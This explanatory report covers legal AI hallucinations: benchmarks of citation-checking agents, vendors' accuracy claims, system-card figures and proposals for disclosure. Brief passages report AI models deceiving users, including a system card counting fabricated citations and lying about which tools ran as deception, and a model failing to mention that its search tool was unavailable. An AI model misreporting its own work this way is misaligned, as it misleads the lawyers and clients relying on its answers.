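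Li and colleagues tested finished deep research systems on Chinese law. The system from Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, supplied the most legal evidence of the seven systems but had the least trustworthy citations, with a trust score of 0.72. The deep research product from Deli, a legal AI company, scored 0.81, almost the same as Deli's ordinary legal assistant at 0.80. In this test, deep research didn't reliably make citations more trustworthy.

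They also gave one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, additional search tools one at a time. A statute search raised its trust score from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding a case search increased the number of case citations across the 72 reports from 4 to 146 but lowered the trust score to 0.74. The reports contained much more evidence, but more of it was wrong or misused. Adding web search left the trust score unchanged. This trade-off could matter more in American legal research, which depends more heavily on cases, but no comparable test has measured it on the main American products.

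## Can software catch false citations before filing?

Software can now find nearly all invented cases in a draft if it can search a database of decisions. It is less reliable at catching wrong page numbers and misstated holdings, and it flags many correct citations as wrong. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 look for errors planted in real briefs, it found 84.4% of them, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong.

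### How a checker works

A checker first extracts each citation, such as "Vela v. City of Houston, 216 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001)", and splits it into its parts. It also has to standardise abbreviations. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the documentation for CourtListener's lookup service, gives the example of "1 H. 150", which could refer to a reporter from Ohio, Hawaii or New York.

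Next, the checker looks up the citation. CourtListener's service covers about 18 million citations, but not statutes or law journals. It returns different results for a reporter it does not recognise and a well-formed citation it cannot find. The latter may still be real.

If the lookup finds a case, the checker compares its name with the one in the draft. *Vela* cannot pass both steps, because the decision is in volume 276, not 216. A lawyer made that mistake in a brief that predates AI drafting, and an AI agent found it, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

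The remaining checks require the text of the opinion. To check a pincite, the software needs a copy with the official page numbers. To check a quotation, it searches for the quoted words. To check a holding, a language model has to read the opinion and judge whether the court decided the point. The checker then marks each item as correct, false or unresolved.

A model's memory is a poor substitute for looking up a citation in a database. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without any database. In one task, the models had to find and correct wrong volumes, pages and reporters in legal paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 45 out of 100, while a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 58. Such a small model probably has not memorized more case law than Claude, so the scores may depend as much on how readily a model reports an error as on how much it has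 memorized. No model scored above 7 when asked to name the authorities a court had relied on.

### Errors planted in real briefs

Liu and colleagues built a test set, LePhantomCite, from 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from federal appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021, half of them with planted errors. The other 300 are the model-written holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study, most of them wrong. The researchers planted errors of five types:

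- For a non-existent case, they combined random numbers with a reporter series that doesn't exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183".
- For a mismatched name, they swapped in the name or reference of another real case, so *Cinel v. Connick* became *Boone v. Vinson* at the same volume and page.
- For a wrong pincite, they substituted an earlier page of the same decision.
- For a misquotation, a language model replaced a word or two with synonyms.
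- For a misstated holding, a language model changed the legal point. One altered sentence refers to the Eighth Amendment where the original referred to a District of Columbia statute.

Liu and colleagues tested five models as agents that could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and search within them. Each agent could take up to 30 steps per text and kept a written record of what it had confirmed, rejected or left unresolved. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with access to CourtListener and the web. The results below come from 390 of the texts.

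| System | Precision | Recall | Recall without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 35.1% |

With the tools, all five models found a larger share of the errors (higher recall), but a larger share of the flags from Gemini and the two Qwen models were false alarms (lower precision). GPT-5 found the most errors, while Claude Code's flags were correct far more often. Claude Code ran on different agent software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the underlying models.

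Recall varied widely by type of error.

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

Checkers could have earned their perfect scores for non-existent cases by rejecting the made-up reporter series, without searching for the cases. Chatbots usually invent more plausible citations, like the one for *Varghese* in *Mata*, which led to a real case with a different name. The scores for mismatched names are therefore better evidence that a checker would catch such a fake, and GPT-5 also caught every mismatched name.

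### Where the misses and false alarms came from

Judging by the recall figures, GPT-5 missed 49 of 314 planted errors, and about half of the misses were wrong pincites. Many free copies of opinions lack official page numbers. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text. In one excerpt, GPT-5 was still searching the web at step 28 for a paginated copy of a Supreme Court decision.

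GPT-5 also used its steps inefficiently. It ran out of steps in 36.7% of its misses and repeated an identical citation lookup in 39.7% of the texts. Another 30.6% of misses came from unreliable behaviour, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. Better engineering could probably fix much of this, but whole briefs would be harder to check than these excerpts, which had a median of two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

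Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code flagged about 11%. Weaker models tended to treat a missing record as proof of fabrication, while stronger ones searched elsewhere. When CourtListener had no match for "2006 WL 644442", a Westlaw number for *Walters v. Benedict College*, GPT-5 searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case, and accepted the citation.

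These gaps appear to account for a more modest share of the weaker models' false alarms than the "substantial" share Liu and colleagues describe. Gemini wrongly flagged 87 of the missing citations, but its precision and recall imply about 1,000 false alarms in total. Even if each of those 87 produced three flags, they would explain only about a quarter of that total.

More than ten of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were real mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, so the researchers changed the answer key to count them as errors. They checked only GPT-5's flags for such mistakes, which may have slightly favoured it over the other systems.

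### How many flags would be right in an ordinary brief?

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false, far more than in a normal brief. When errors are rarer, a checker has fewer to find but can still raise false alarms about all the correct citations, so its precision falls. If *b* is the share of citations that are false, *r* is recall and *f* is the number of false alarms per correct citation, then

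precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Liu and colleagues don't report *f*, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The whole set has 4,499 citations, so the 30% of texts in the test should contain about 1,350. Subtracting the 314 planted errors leaves about 1,036 correct citations. GPT-5 found 265 of the errors at 40.8% precision, so it must have raised about 384 false alarms, or about 37 for every 100 correct citations. The same calculation gives about 6 per 100 for Claude Code.

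Suppose a brief has 100 citations and five are false. That rate is plausible for an unchecked AI draft, since 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were false in the test of ChatGPT models.

| Checker | Errors found, out of five | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 4.2 | 35 | 11% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 3.1 | 6 | 36% |

If only one citation in 100 were false, about 2% of GPT-5's flags and 10% of Claude Code's would be right.

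These figures are rough because the systems flag spans of text, not whole citations. One correct citation could produce separate flags for its reference, quotation and holding, so GPT-5's 35 false alarms might concern fewer than 35 citations. The estimate also assumes that the 390 texts have the same average number of citations as the full set, and that the brief contains the same types of errors as those planted in the texts.

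Claude Code has the better overall score on the benchmark, but that score weights precision and recall equally. In a court filing, missing an invented case can do much more harm than looking up a real one unnecessarily, so a lawyer might reasonably prefer GPT-5's longer list of flags. Neither system is reliable enough to check a brief by itself. If misses are independent, GPT-5 would find all five errors about 43% of the time and Claude Code about 10% of the time.

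When fabricated references are rare, checking mistakes can also make them seem more common than they are. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17% of references in AI survey papers were phantom citations. That figure came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references. A recheck of 50 surveys using their source files found that about 0.14% of references were fabricated. At that rate, a checker that caught every fabrication but wrongly flagged 1% of real references would raise about seven false alarms for each fabricated reference.

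### Checking a claim against the right opinion

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested the last step of checking on its own by giving models the full opinion. Its benchmark, PARCEL, uses the kind of short explanation that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A language model wrote 849 accurate explanations of 85 decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025, then altered them to create false ones.

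The full set has 3,396 claims. A quarter are supported by the opinion, half contradict it, and a quarter add something the opinion doesn't contain. The contradictions include reversed outcomes and points from a dissent presented as the court's ruling. The unsupported additions include precedents that the court never cited and arguments it never addressed.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted as supported | Claims without support accepted as supported |
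|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

All seven models were worse at detecting missing support than contradictions, though the difference was tiny for Gemini 3 Flash. A model can detect a contradiction by comparing the claim with a specific passage, but it has to check the whole opinion to establish that support is missing. Llama correctly identified only 24% of the claims that added an uncited precedent, compared with 95% for Gemini 3 Flash.

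Gemini 3 Flash's lead may be partly due to the study's design. Demir and Canbaz used the model to collect example explanations from real briefs, and apparently also to write the test claims. Some of the labels are stricter than a lawyer would need. One claim describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion cites only the section number of the law creating that offence, so the benchmark counts the description as unsupported even though it is legally accurate.

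The results suggest that false alarms would be much less of a problem if checkers always had the right text. On average, the seven models wrongly rejected 2.2% of supported claims and wrongly accepted about 8% of unsupported ones. In a brief with 100 claims, five of them unsupported, a model with those error rates would catch about 4.6 of the five and raise about two false alarms, so about 69% of its flags would be right. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a model wrote the accurate claims directly from the opinions, and lawyers often stretch a case further.

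Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. A simple majority vote might not help, though. On 158 claims, at least four models failed, so the vote could be wrong on up to 4.7% of the set, compared with about 3% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

### Independent tests of commercial checkers

Lawyers can buy many citation checkers, but independent tests are scarce. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists seven products, some of them free, but gives no accuracy figures for any.

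A legal journalist tested CiteCheck AI, one of the seven tools, for LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025). The tool looks up citations in CourtListener and compares case names, using a similarity threshold of 80%. It marked all the invented cases in the *Mata* filing as invalid in about 50 seconds. It also caught fake citations the journalist added to a real appeal brief.

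However, it marked several real cases in that brief as invalid. Some had only a Westlaw number, and the tool gave them the same "not found" message as the fakes. It also rejected a case because the brief wrote "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice", a similarity of 71.7%. The journalist preferred these false alarms to missed fakes. A trial with two filings can show how such a tool fails but is too small to estimate how often it does.

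There is more evidence on citators. Ambrogi describes a 2018 study in which the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. Hellyer examined 357 instances in which at least one of the three services recorded that a later decision had treated a case negatively. All three recorded the negative treatment in only 53. Counting both missed and wrongly described treatment, he found failure rates of 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. The sample left out cases with no recorded negative treatment, so these rates don't apply to citations in general, and the services may have improved since. But the results are a reason not to treat a clean citator result as proof that a case is still good law.

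### People without access to Westlaw or Lexis

American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. About 10% of the distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected had no match in CourtListener, and most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a case is still good law.

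The researchers planted no errors in the benchmark's Westlaw-only citations, so GPT-5's perfect score on invented cases doesn't show that it could tell a fake Westlaw number from a real one without access to Westlaw. Fake Westlaw numbers are common in practice, though; PracticeSource's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* reports that most of the recent filings it reviewed with fabricated citations included at least one.

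Gaps in free case databases matter most for self-represented litigants, who seldom have a Westlaw or Lexis subscription. If a free checker can't find a case, they may drop a real authority that would have helped them, or keep a fake one because they assume the database is incomplete. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* tells readers that small citation errors are common, but that AI may have invented a case if they can't find any information about it. If the decision is unpublished, however, they may find nothing because they don't have Westlaw.

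PracticeSource proposes that Westlaw and Lexis let anyone verify their citation numbers, and that more courts require lawyers to file copies of the unpublished cases they cite, as a federal appeals rule already does. Either change would help people confirm that a case exists, and copies would also show what it says. Liu and colleagues want courts to provide free official versions of all opinions and to consider screening filings automatically, so that clerks could raise problems early.

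Canada has already solved much of the access problem for human readers. CanLII, a non-profit database maintained by the country's law societies, offers free judgments from every Canadian jurisdiction, with generally complete coverage since 2001. In 2025 an Ontario tribunal wrote that checking whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated agents, so litigants can't use a free AI checker to search it for them.

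## What do developers tell users about known failures?

Legal publishers tell customers that their AI tools can make mistakes, but disclose little about how often mistakes happen or which kinds of questions cause them. Lawyers could use that information to decide which answers to check most carefully. OpenAI and Anthropic publish more figures about their general models, but few of those figures concern law.

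### The claims of 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, said that no generative AI platform is "hallucination-free", according to the ABA Journal's *LexisNexis announces new generative artificial intelligence platform*. Five months later, LexisNexis advertised "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" in its press release launching Lexis+ AI. The two statements are compatible because Pfeifer was talking about a platform's entire output, while LexisNexis made its promise only about linked citations.

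A busy lawyer could easily miss the difference between hallucination-free citations and hallucination-free answers, since even a specialist legal technology blog confused the two in a headline. The full headline of LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) mentions hallucination-free answers to legal questions, although the article correctly describes the promise as one about citations.

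Casetext made a broader claim about the original CoCounsel, which it built on GPT-4 before Thomson Reuters bought the company. Magesh and colleagues quote the company as saying that CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because controls limited it to answering from reliable sources or not answering at all. Casetext wrote in *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys* that this left "no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate".

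That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can misread a reliable source. Casetext also seems to have expected some errors, since the same post described a process that flags potential inaccuracies for review before users see them. Casetext reported more than 4,000 hours of work and about 30,000 test questions before the launch, but not how many of the answers were wrong.

Thomson Reuters launched Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in November 2023. In the company's *Introducing AI-Assisted Research*, product director Erik Lindberg described ChatGPT's hallucinations as plausible but completely false responses. He added, "We avoid that by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw." On the same page, the company told users to read the linked documents and to check a response before relying on it.

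In Thomson Reuters' *Generative AI Insights from Joel Hron*, an interviewer asked whether the company's use of ChatGPT would produce fake citations like those in *Mata*. Hron answered "No", then explained that retrieval "helps us reduce errors", which does not establish that fake citations would never appear.

| Claim | What it promises, read closely | What a hurried reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
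| Casetext: CoCounsel "does not make up facts" | The tool invents nothing, because every answer comes from a known source | The answers don't need checking |
| LexisNexis: "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Every linked citation leads to a real document | Every cited case supports the answer, or every answer is true |
| Thomson Reuters: "We avoid that" | The tool doesn't give plausible answers that are completely false | The answers contain no false statements |

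LexisNexis made the narrowest of these promises, which was about links, so it was the easiest to keep. In spring 2024, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers by Magesh and colleagues' definition, but most of those errors would not have broken that promise.

### How LexisNexis changed its wording

LexisNexis explained its claim more fully in 2024 in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*. The company's Serena Wellen wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and that no generative AI tool could deliver 100% accuracy. Wellen repeated that all linked citations were hallucination-free and told users to review any citation without a link.

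In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, Pfeifer said that a missing link means LexisNexis could not validate the citation against its own data, and that the product discloses this to users. This disclosure is useful because it identifies citations that are more likely to be false, but it could also make users too confident in the linked ones. When Lexis+ AI presented the overruled *Arturo D.* rule as good law, it cited *People v. Lopez*, a real decision that contradicts that rule.

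LexisNexis later rewrote Wellen's article. The newer version, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (2024), describes the linked citations as "verified and reliable" instead of "hallucination-free", though the old phrase is still in the web address. The article is still dated 3 May 2024 and has no note of the change, so readers can't tell when or why LexisNexis changed it.

The original American article quotes the launch slogan as "with linked hallucination-free legal citations". Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, the British edition on the company's UK site, gives it as "with linked legal citations".

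By May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was advertising ways that Lexis+ AI "reduces" the risk of hallucination and describing its citations as real, verifiable and linked. These claims are more accurate, but a lawyer still can't tell from them how much risk remains.

### Warnings and "Fiduciary-Grade AI"

In 2024, the homepage of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research carried a permanent warning that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that lawyers should always do other research as well, to understand the finer points and to "further improve accuracy". Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, included the text of the warning in a reply to Magesh and colleagues, which Thomson Reuters published.

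Lawyers can learn from this warning that they have to do more research, but not what the errors look like, how often "occasionally" is, or which questions are riskier. The wording also makes the extra research sound like a way to improve an already good answer. Some answers were wrong, such as the one in which Westlaw's tool attributed to the Supreme Court the opposite of its holding in *Robers*.

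Dahn suggested that the study found more errors than the company's own tests partly because it used types of question that customers rarely or never asked. One lesson, Dahn wrote, was that products like this "could be more explicit about specific limitations". The warning on the homepage didn't list the types of question users should avoid.

Thomson Reuters (2024) described the product's name as another kind of warning. Lawyers in early trials said they would always check an answer against primary sources if they knew AI had generated it, so the company put "AI" in the name. The name of its current product, CoCounsel Legal, does not include "AI".

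The company's newer marketing emphasises confidence. In *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, Ju calls CoCounsel Legal "Fiduciary-Grade AI", a trademarked phrase that evokes a professional's legal duty to put a client's interests first. Ju says small firms can use the tool to "cite with confidence, and defend every argument", but also writes that every lawyer has "an ethical duty to validate AI-generated research output".

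Ju gives no error rate for CoCounsel Legal, and recommends a benchmark called CoCoBench to buyers without including any results from it. Every table row about CoCounsel Legal has a tick. Ju is more specific about a competitor's limitations, writing that deep research in Lexis+ with Protégé runs only on two OpenAI models and only when the user selects web sources.

Thomson Reuters also sends mixed messages about checking. Its *Why source quality determines AI reliability in legal work* criticizes general AI tools because lawyers have to verify every output, which it calls "time-consuming and counterproductive". But users of CoCounsel Legal have the same duty. The company's *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* makes the more defensible argument that direct links to sources make checking quicker.

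Thomson Reuters' explanations of why AI fails are also inconsistent. *Why your legal AI needs more than the open web* quotes an employee, McConnell, as saying that the problem at a previous company "wasn't the model", but "the noise in the data". Westlaw's data are much cleaner than the open web, but faulty reasoning still contributed to about three times as many of its AI tool's hallucinations in 2024 as poor retrieval did. Models have improved since then, but that result is a reason to doubt that good data are enough. The company is more candid in *Accuracy in AI*, which says that retrieval "does have its limitations" and works less well on abstract concepts and nuances.

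The law firm Steptoe describes the limits of CoCounsel's linked citations more clearly than the product's marketing does. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* says that a link shows a source exists, but not that the source supports the sentence citing it, is still good law or fits the facts of the case.

### Accuracy figures without the data

Dahn's reply also includes an overall accuracy figure, which is rare. According to Dahn, internal tests on hundreds of real research questions showed that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate on the kinds of question customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreements.

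Thomson Reuters didn't release the questions, the answers or the grading rules with the figure, so readers can't tell whether an incomplete answer counted as inaccurate, or how the company treated an answer with one false sentence. Magesh and colleagues rated only 42% of the same tool's answers as accurate, but they deliberately chose hard questions and counted correct answers without citations as incomplete, so both figures could be correct.

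Even at 90% accuracy, a lawyer who asks ten questions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer, if errors are independent. Thomson Reuters reported in August 2024 that customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions to the tool, so a 10% error rate would mean about 150,000 inaccurate answers. Many of those errors may have been minor, but the company's figure doesn't show how many.

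LexisNexis disclosed less, since Pfeifer's claim of a much lower hallucination rate came without a figure.

Outsiders can't easily fill this gap. Magesh and colleagues write that legal AI products have "far more restrictive conditions of use" than AI systems in other fields. They had to enter every question by hand through the vendors' websites, and Thomson Reuters at first refused them access to Westlaw's tool. Researchers can send thousands of questions to a general model automatically, which probably helps explain why so much of the research covers ChatGPT and Claude. Magesh and colleagues still published results for all three products, so the restrictions don't completely prevent independent testing.

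### The companies missing from the Vals study

Vals AI's independent October 2025 study of legal research found that ChatGPT and three smaller legal products outscored lawyers, but it has no figures for the largest vendors. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. A third company, vLex, agreed to enter its Vincent AI but withdrew before publication.

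A spokesperson for vLex said that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. This objection has some merit. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), Vals AI sent each question once, with no follow-up, so the test left out much of what a lawyer does with a full product. But law firms supplied the questions, answering research questions is a central purpose of these tools, and the three smaller vendors accepted the same conditions.

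Vals AI gives a slightly different account of the absences. Its first legal AI report, in February 2025, was originally meant to cover legal research as well as tasks such as summarising documents. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that, according to Vals AI, some vendors had opted into the research part but declined to take part once it became a separate study. LexisNexis had already withdrawn from the February report.

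Artificial Lawyer discusses several possible reasons why vendors stay out of studies. Some vendors complain that their products change too much in the three months between testing and publication, though this affects every participant. Others might think that the tasks suit their competitors better. The most persuasive explanation is that a market leader has more to lose, because scoring even one point below a small rival would be embarrassing. Staying out of a study doesn't show that a product would have done badly.

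Thomson Reuters supports independent testing in principle. Dahn wrote in 2024 that there was "a clear need for third-party evaluation" and proposed a consortium to develop benchmarks. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* tells law firms that without benchmarks they could be left guessing whether a tool meets their needs. It then advertises CoCounsel's average score of 79.5% in the February 2025 report, the highest of any participating vendor.

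That score covers extracting data, answering questions about documents, summarising them and building chronologies, but not finding the law. A firm choosing a research tool could easily mistake it for evidence about legal research, especially because the same page lists research among the top uses of AI in legal work generally.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

When AI developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it and what risks they found. These cards often include error rates, which is more than most legal vendors provide, but the developer decides what to measure. When OpenAI opened a website for its safety test results in May 2025, it said it was sharing "a subset" of them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025).

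One card, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), does include a result for law. It describes a test of GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A second model with web access checked the answers for factual errors, and a classifier picked out conversations on five subjects, including "legal and regulatory". With web browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% on all five.

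Fan and colleagues, however, found that 35.6% of the same model's claims on legal questions were hallucinated when it had web search and extended reasoning. OpenAI looked for false statements in everyday conversations, while Fan and colleagues used difficult questions and also counted a true claim as hallucinated if the cited source did not support it. Their test is closer to what a lawyer does when looking for citations for a brief.

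Error rates here also depend on whether they count claims or answers. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports two overall figures from the card for GPT-5.2 Thinking: 0.8% of its claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. If both are true, its answers averaged at least about seven claims. The result below 1% for law is probably also a rate per claim. If so, the share of legal answers with an error would be higher.

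Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic. The company counts "fabricating facts or citations" as deception, along with behaviour such as lying about which tools the model ran. It doesn't give a separate rate for fabricated citations, so lawyers can't use this figure to estimate how often they will see one.

OpenAI published less about law with a later model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no result for legal questions, and it reports factual accuracy only for conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that the error rates in this test are much higher than in normal use.

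In another test from that card, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of failing to mention the problem was ten times Astra's. A lawyer using the older model, Sol, might therefore think it had looked up a case when it was answering from memory.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, instead reports a net score for factual accuracy. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without web search on factual questions in 41 subjects. It subtracted wrong answers from right ones and counted abstentions as zero, which is the scoring rule with a one-point penalty described earlier. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, apparently out of a maximum of 1.

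A score of 0.57 could mean that the model got 57% of questions right and declined the rest, or that it answered everything and got 21.5% wrong. Anthropic shows the actual split in a chart but doesn't break the results down by subject, so a lawyer can't use them to judge how reliable the model is on law.

Anthropic's card includes a legal test, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. Its assignments resemble those a law firm partner might give an associate, with emails, templates and other documents to work from. Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the grading criteria on average, but it met every criterion in only 19.1% of the 1,235 assignments. For a firm that wants AI to draft documents, this means about four in five drafts will probably need some correction or addition. The benchmark doesn't measure hallucination, because a model can fail a criterion by leaving something out, and the assignments don't test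 case-law research.

A system card also describes a model, not the legal product that a publisher builds with it. According to Ju, CoCounsel Legal uses models such as Claude. Thomson Reuters adds its own legal database and citator, which could prevent some of Claude's errors, and its own search system, which could introduce others. Anthropic's figures can't measure the net effect of these additions, so a lawyer would need results from CoCounsel Legal itself.

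## What should developers disclose, and what does the law require?

Neither American nor EU law generally requires a company to tell lawyers how often its research tool hallucinates. American law mostly targets false or unsupported claims, which a company can avoid by not publishing an error rate. The EU's AI Act will require accuracy figures for tools that help judges research the law, but only from December 2027. Researchers have proposed much fuller disclosure, and companies that already test their products could provide most of it.

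### Proposals for disclosure

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed a standard form of disclosure in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Developers would publish a short document with each model, covering its intended uses, how they tested it and where it works badly. Mitchell and her colleagues recommended breaking down results by group and condition, because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, they reported separate error rates for older and younger men and women for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

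The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish developed from this idea. A card for a legal research tool would have to cover the whole product, not just the model inside it.

Magesh and colleagues want independent organisations to test legal AI tools. They point out that companies selling facial recognition and hiring software also arranged audits of their own products, and that those audits missed serious problems with accuracy and fairness. They prefer the approach of NIST, the US standards agency, which tests facial recognition software from many companies on images the developers haven't seen and publishes the results. In 2025 they wrote that no trusted body had taken on this role for legal AI. Vals AI has since taken on part of it, but vendors can decline to be tested or withdraw before the results are published.

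Law firms can't easily make up for missing disclosure by testing the tools themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one AI product without producing hard metrics, because checking the output took so much work. Paul Weiss has more than $2 billion in annual revenue, so a two-lawyer practice has little chance of doing better.

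Taranukhin and Shwartz would replace the single hallucination rate with separate results for eight kinds of failure:

- The source doesn't exist.
- The source is real but doesn't support the claim.
- The answer presents a dissent, a passing remark or other weak authority as binding.
- The law comes from the wrong place.
- The law is out of date or not yet in force.
- The rule belongs to a different stage of the case.
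- The answer accepts a false premise.
- The answer is confident although authority is missing or conflicting, or important facts are unknown.

Separate results for each type of error would help lawyers plan their checking. Suppose two tools each hallucinate in 10% of answers, one by inventing cases and the other by applying rules from the wrong stage of a case. A paralegal with a database can catch most of the invented cases in minutes, but recognizing the second tool's errors requires someone who knows procedure.

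Taranukhin and Shwartz also want the score to reflect how a tool handles uncertainty. On a high-risk question, an answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law would get no credit for handling uncertainty, even if the rest were useful. Their method is expensive because a legally trained reviewer has to audit every consequential claim and the authority behind it, but a vendor could still report the eight categories for a sample of answers.

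### What a useful disclosure would contain

The table combines these proposals with problems that have made published figures hard to use.

| Item | What the developer would state | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and unit | Whether misgrounded answers count, and whether the rate is per claim, citation or answer | A 2% error rate per claim can mean that up to 20% of ten-claim answers contain an error |
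| Rate by question type and place | Separate results for case law, statutes, false premises and each jurisdiction | Three models from late 2024 hallucinated on 45% of questions for Los Angeles and 61% for Sydney |
| Sample and margin of error | How many questions, how the developer chose them, and a 95% interval | A small test can't separate a good tool from a mediocre one |
| Version and date | The exact product and model tested, and any major change since | Lexis+ AI's answers changed while researchers were testing it in 2024 |
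| Coverage | Which courts, years and databases the tool searches, and whether it runs a citator | Ask Practical Law AI couldn't search cases or statutes |
| Abstention rate | The share of questions the tool declines or answers incompletely | A tool can halve its hallucination rate by refusing half the questions |
| Known failure patterns | The kinds of mistake that recur, with real examples | A lawyer can check for overruled cases if the tool often cites them |
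| Tester | Who wrote the questions, graded the answers and paid, and who could block publication | A vendor can choose easy questions or withhold a bad result |

Hallucination rates by question type are especially useful because firms do different work, and a firm can't work out its own rate from a single average. Suppose a tool hallucinates on 5% of simple statutory questions and 25% of questions about conflicting cases. A firm whose questions are 80% statutory and 20% about conflicting cases would see an overall rate of 9%, while a firm with the opposite mix would see 21%.

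Magesh and colleagues also ask vendors to disclose what kinds of questions they receive. Vendors could go further and test their tools on a random sample of real questions, which would give a better estimate of everyday error rates than any outside benchmark. They would need customers' permission, because a research question can reveal a client's confidential business.

Developers should state a tool's coverage next to each answer as well as in a separate document. LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) describes court filings against a former Los Angeles homeowner, and Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports seven fake citations across eight filings. The lawyer who used the tool wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. A line under each answer stating that the tool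 had searched no case database could have corrected that belief, while an overall error rate might not have.

### How much a test can show

A test covers only a sample of possible questions, so its result has a margin of error. If a tool hallucinates on a share *p* of *n* questions, the usual approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For Lexis+ AI in spring 2024, *p* was 0.17 and *n* was 202. The margin is about 0.05, so the interval runs from roughly 12% to 22%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new samples of similar questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

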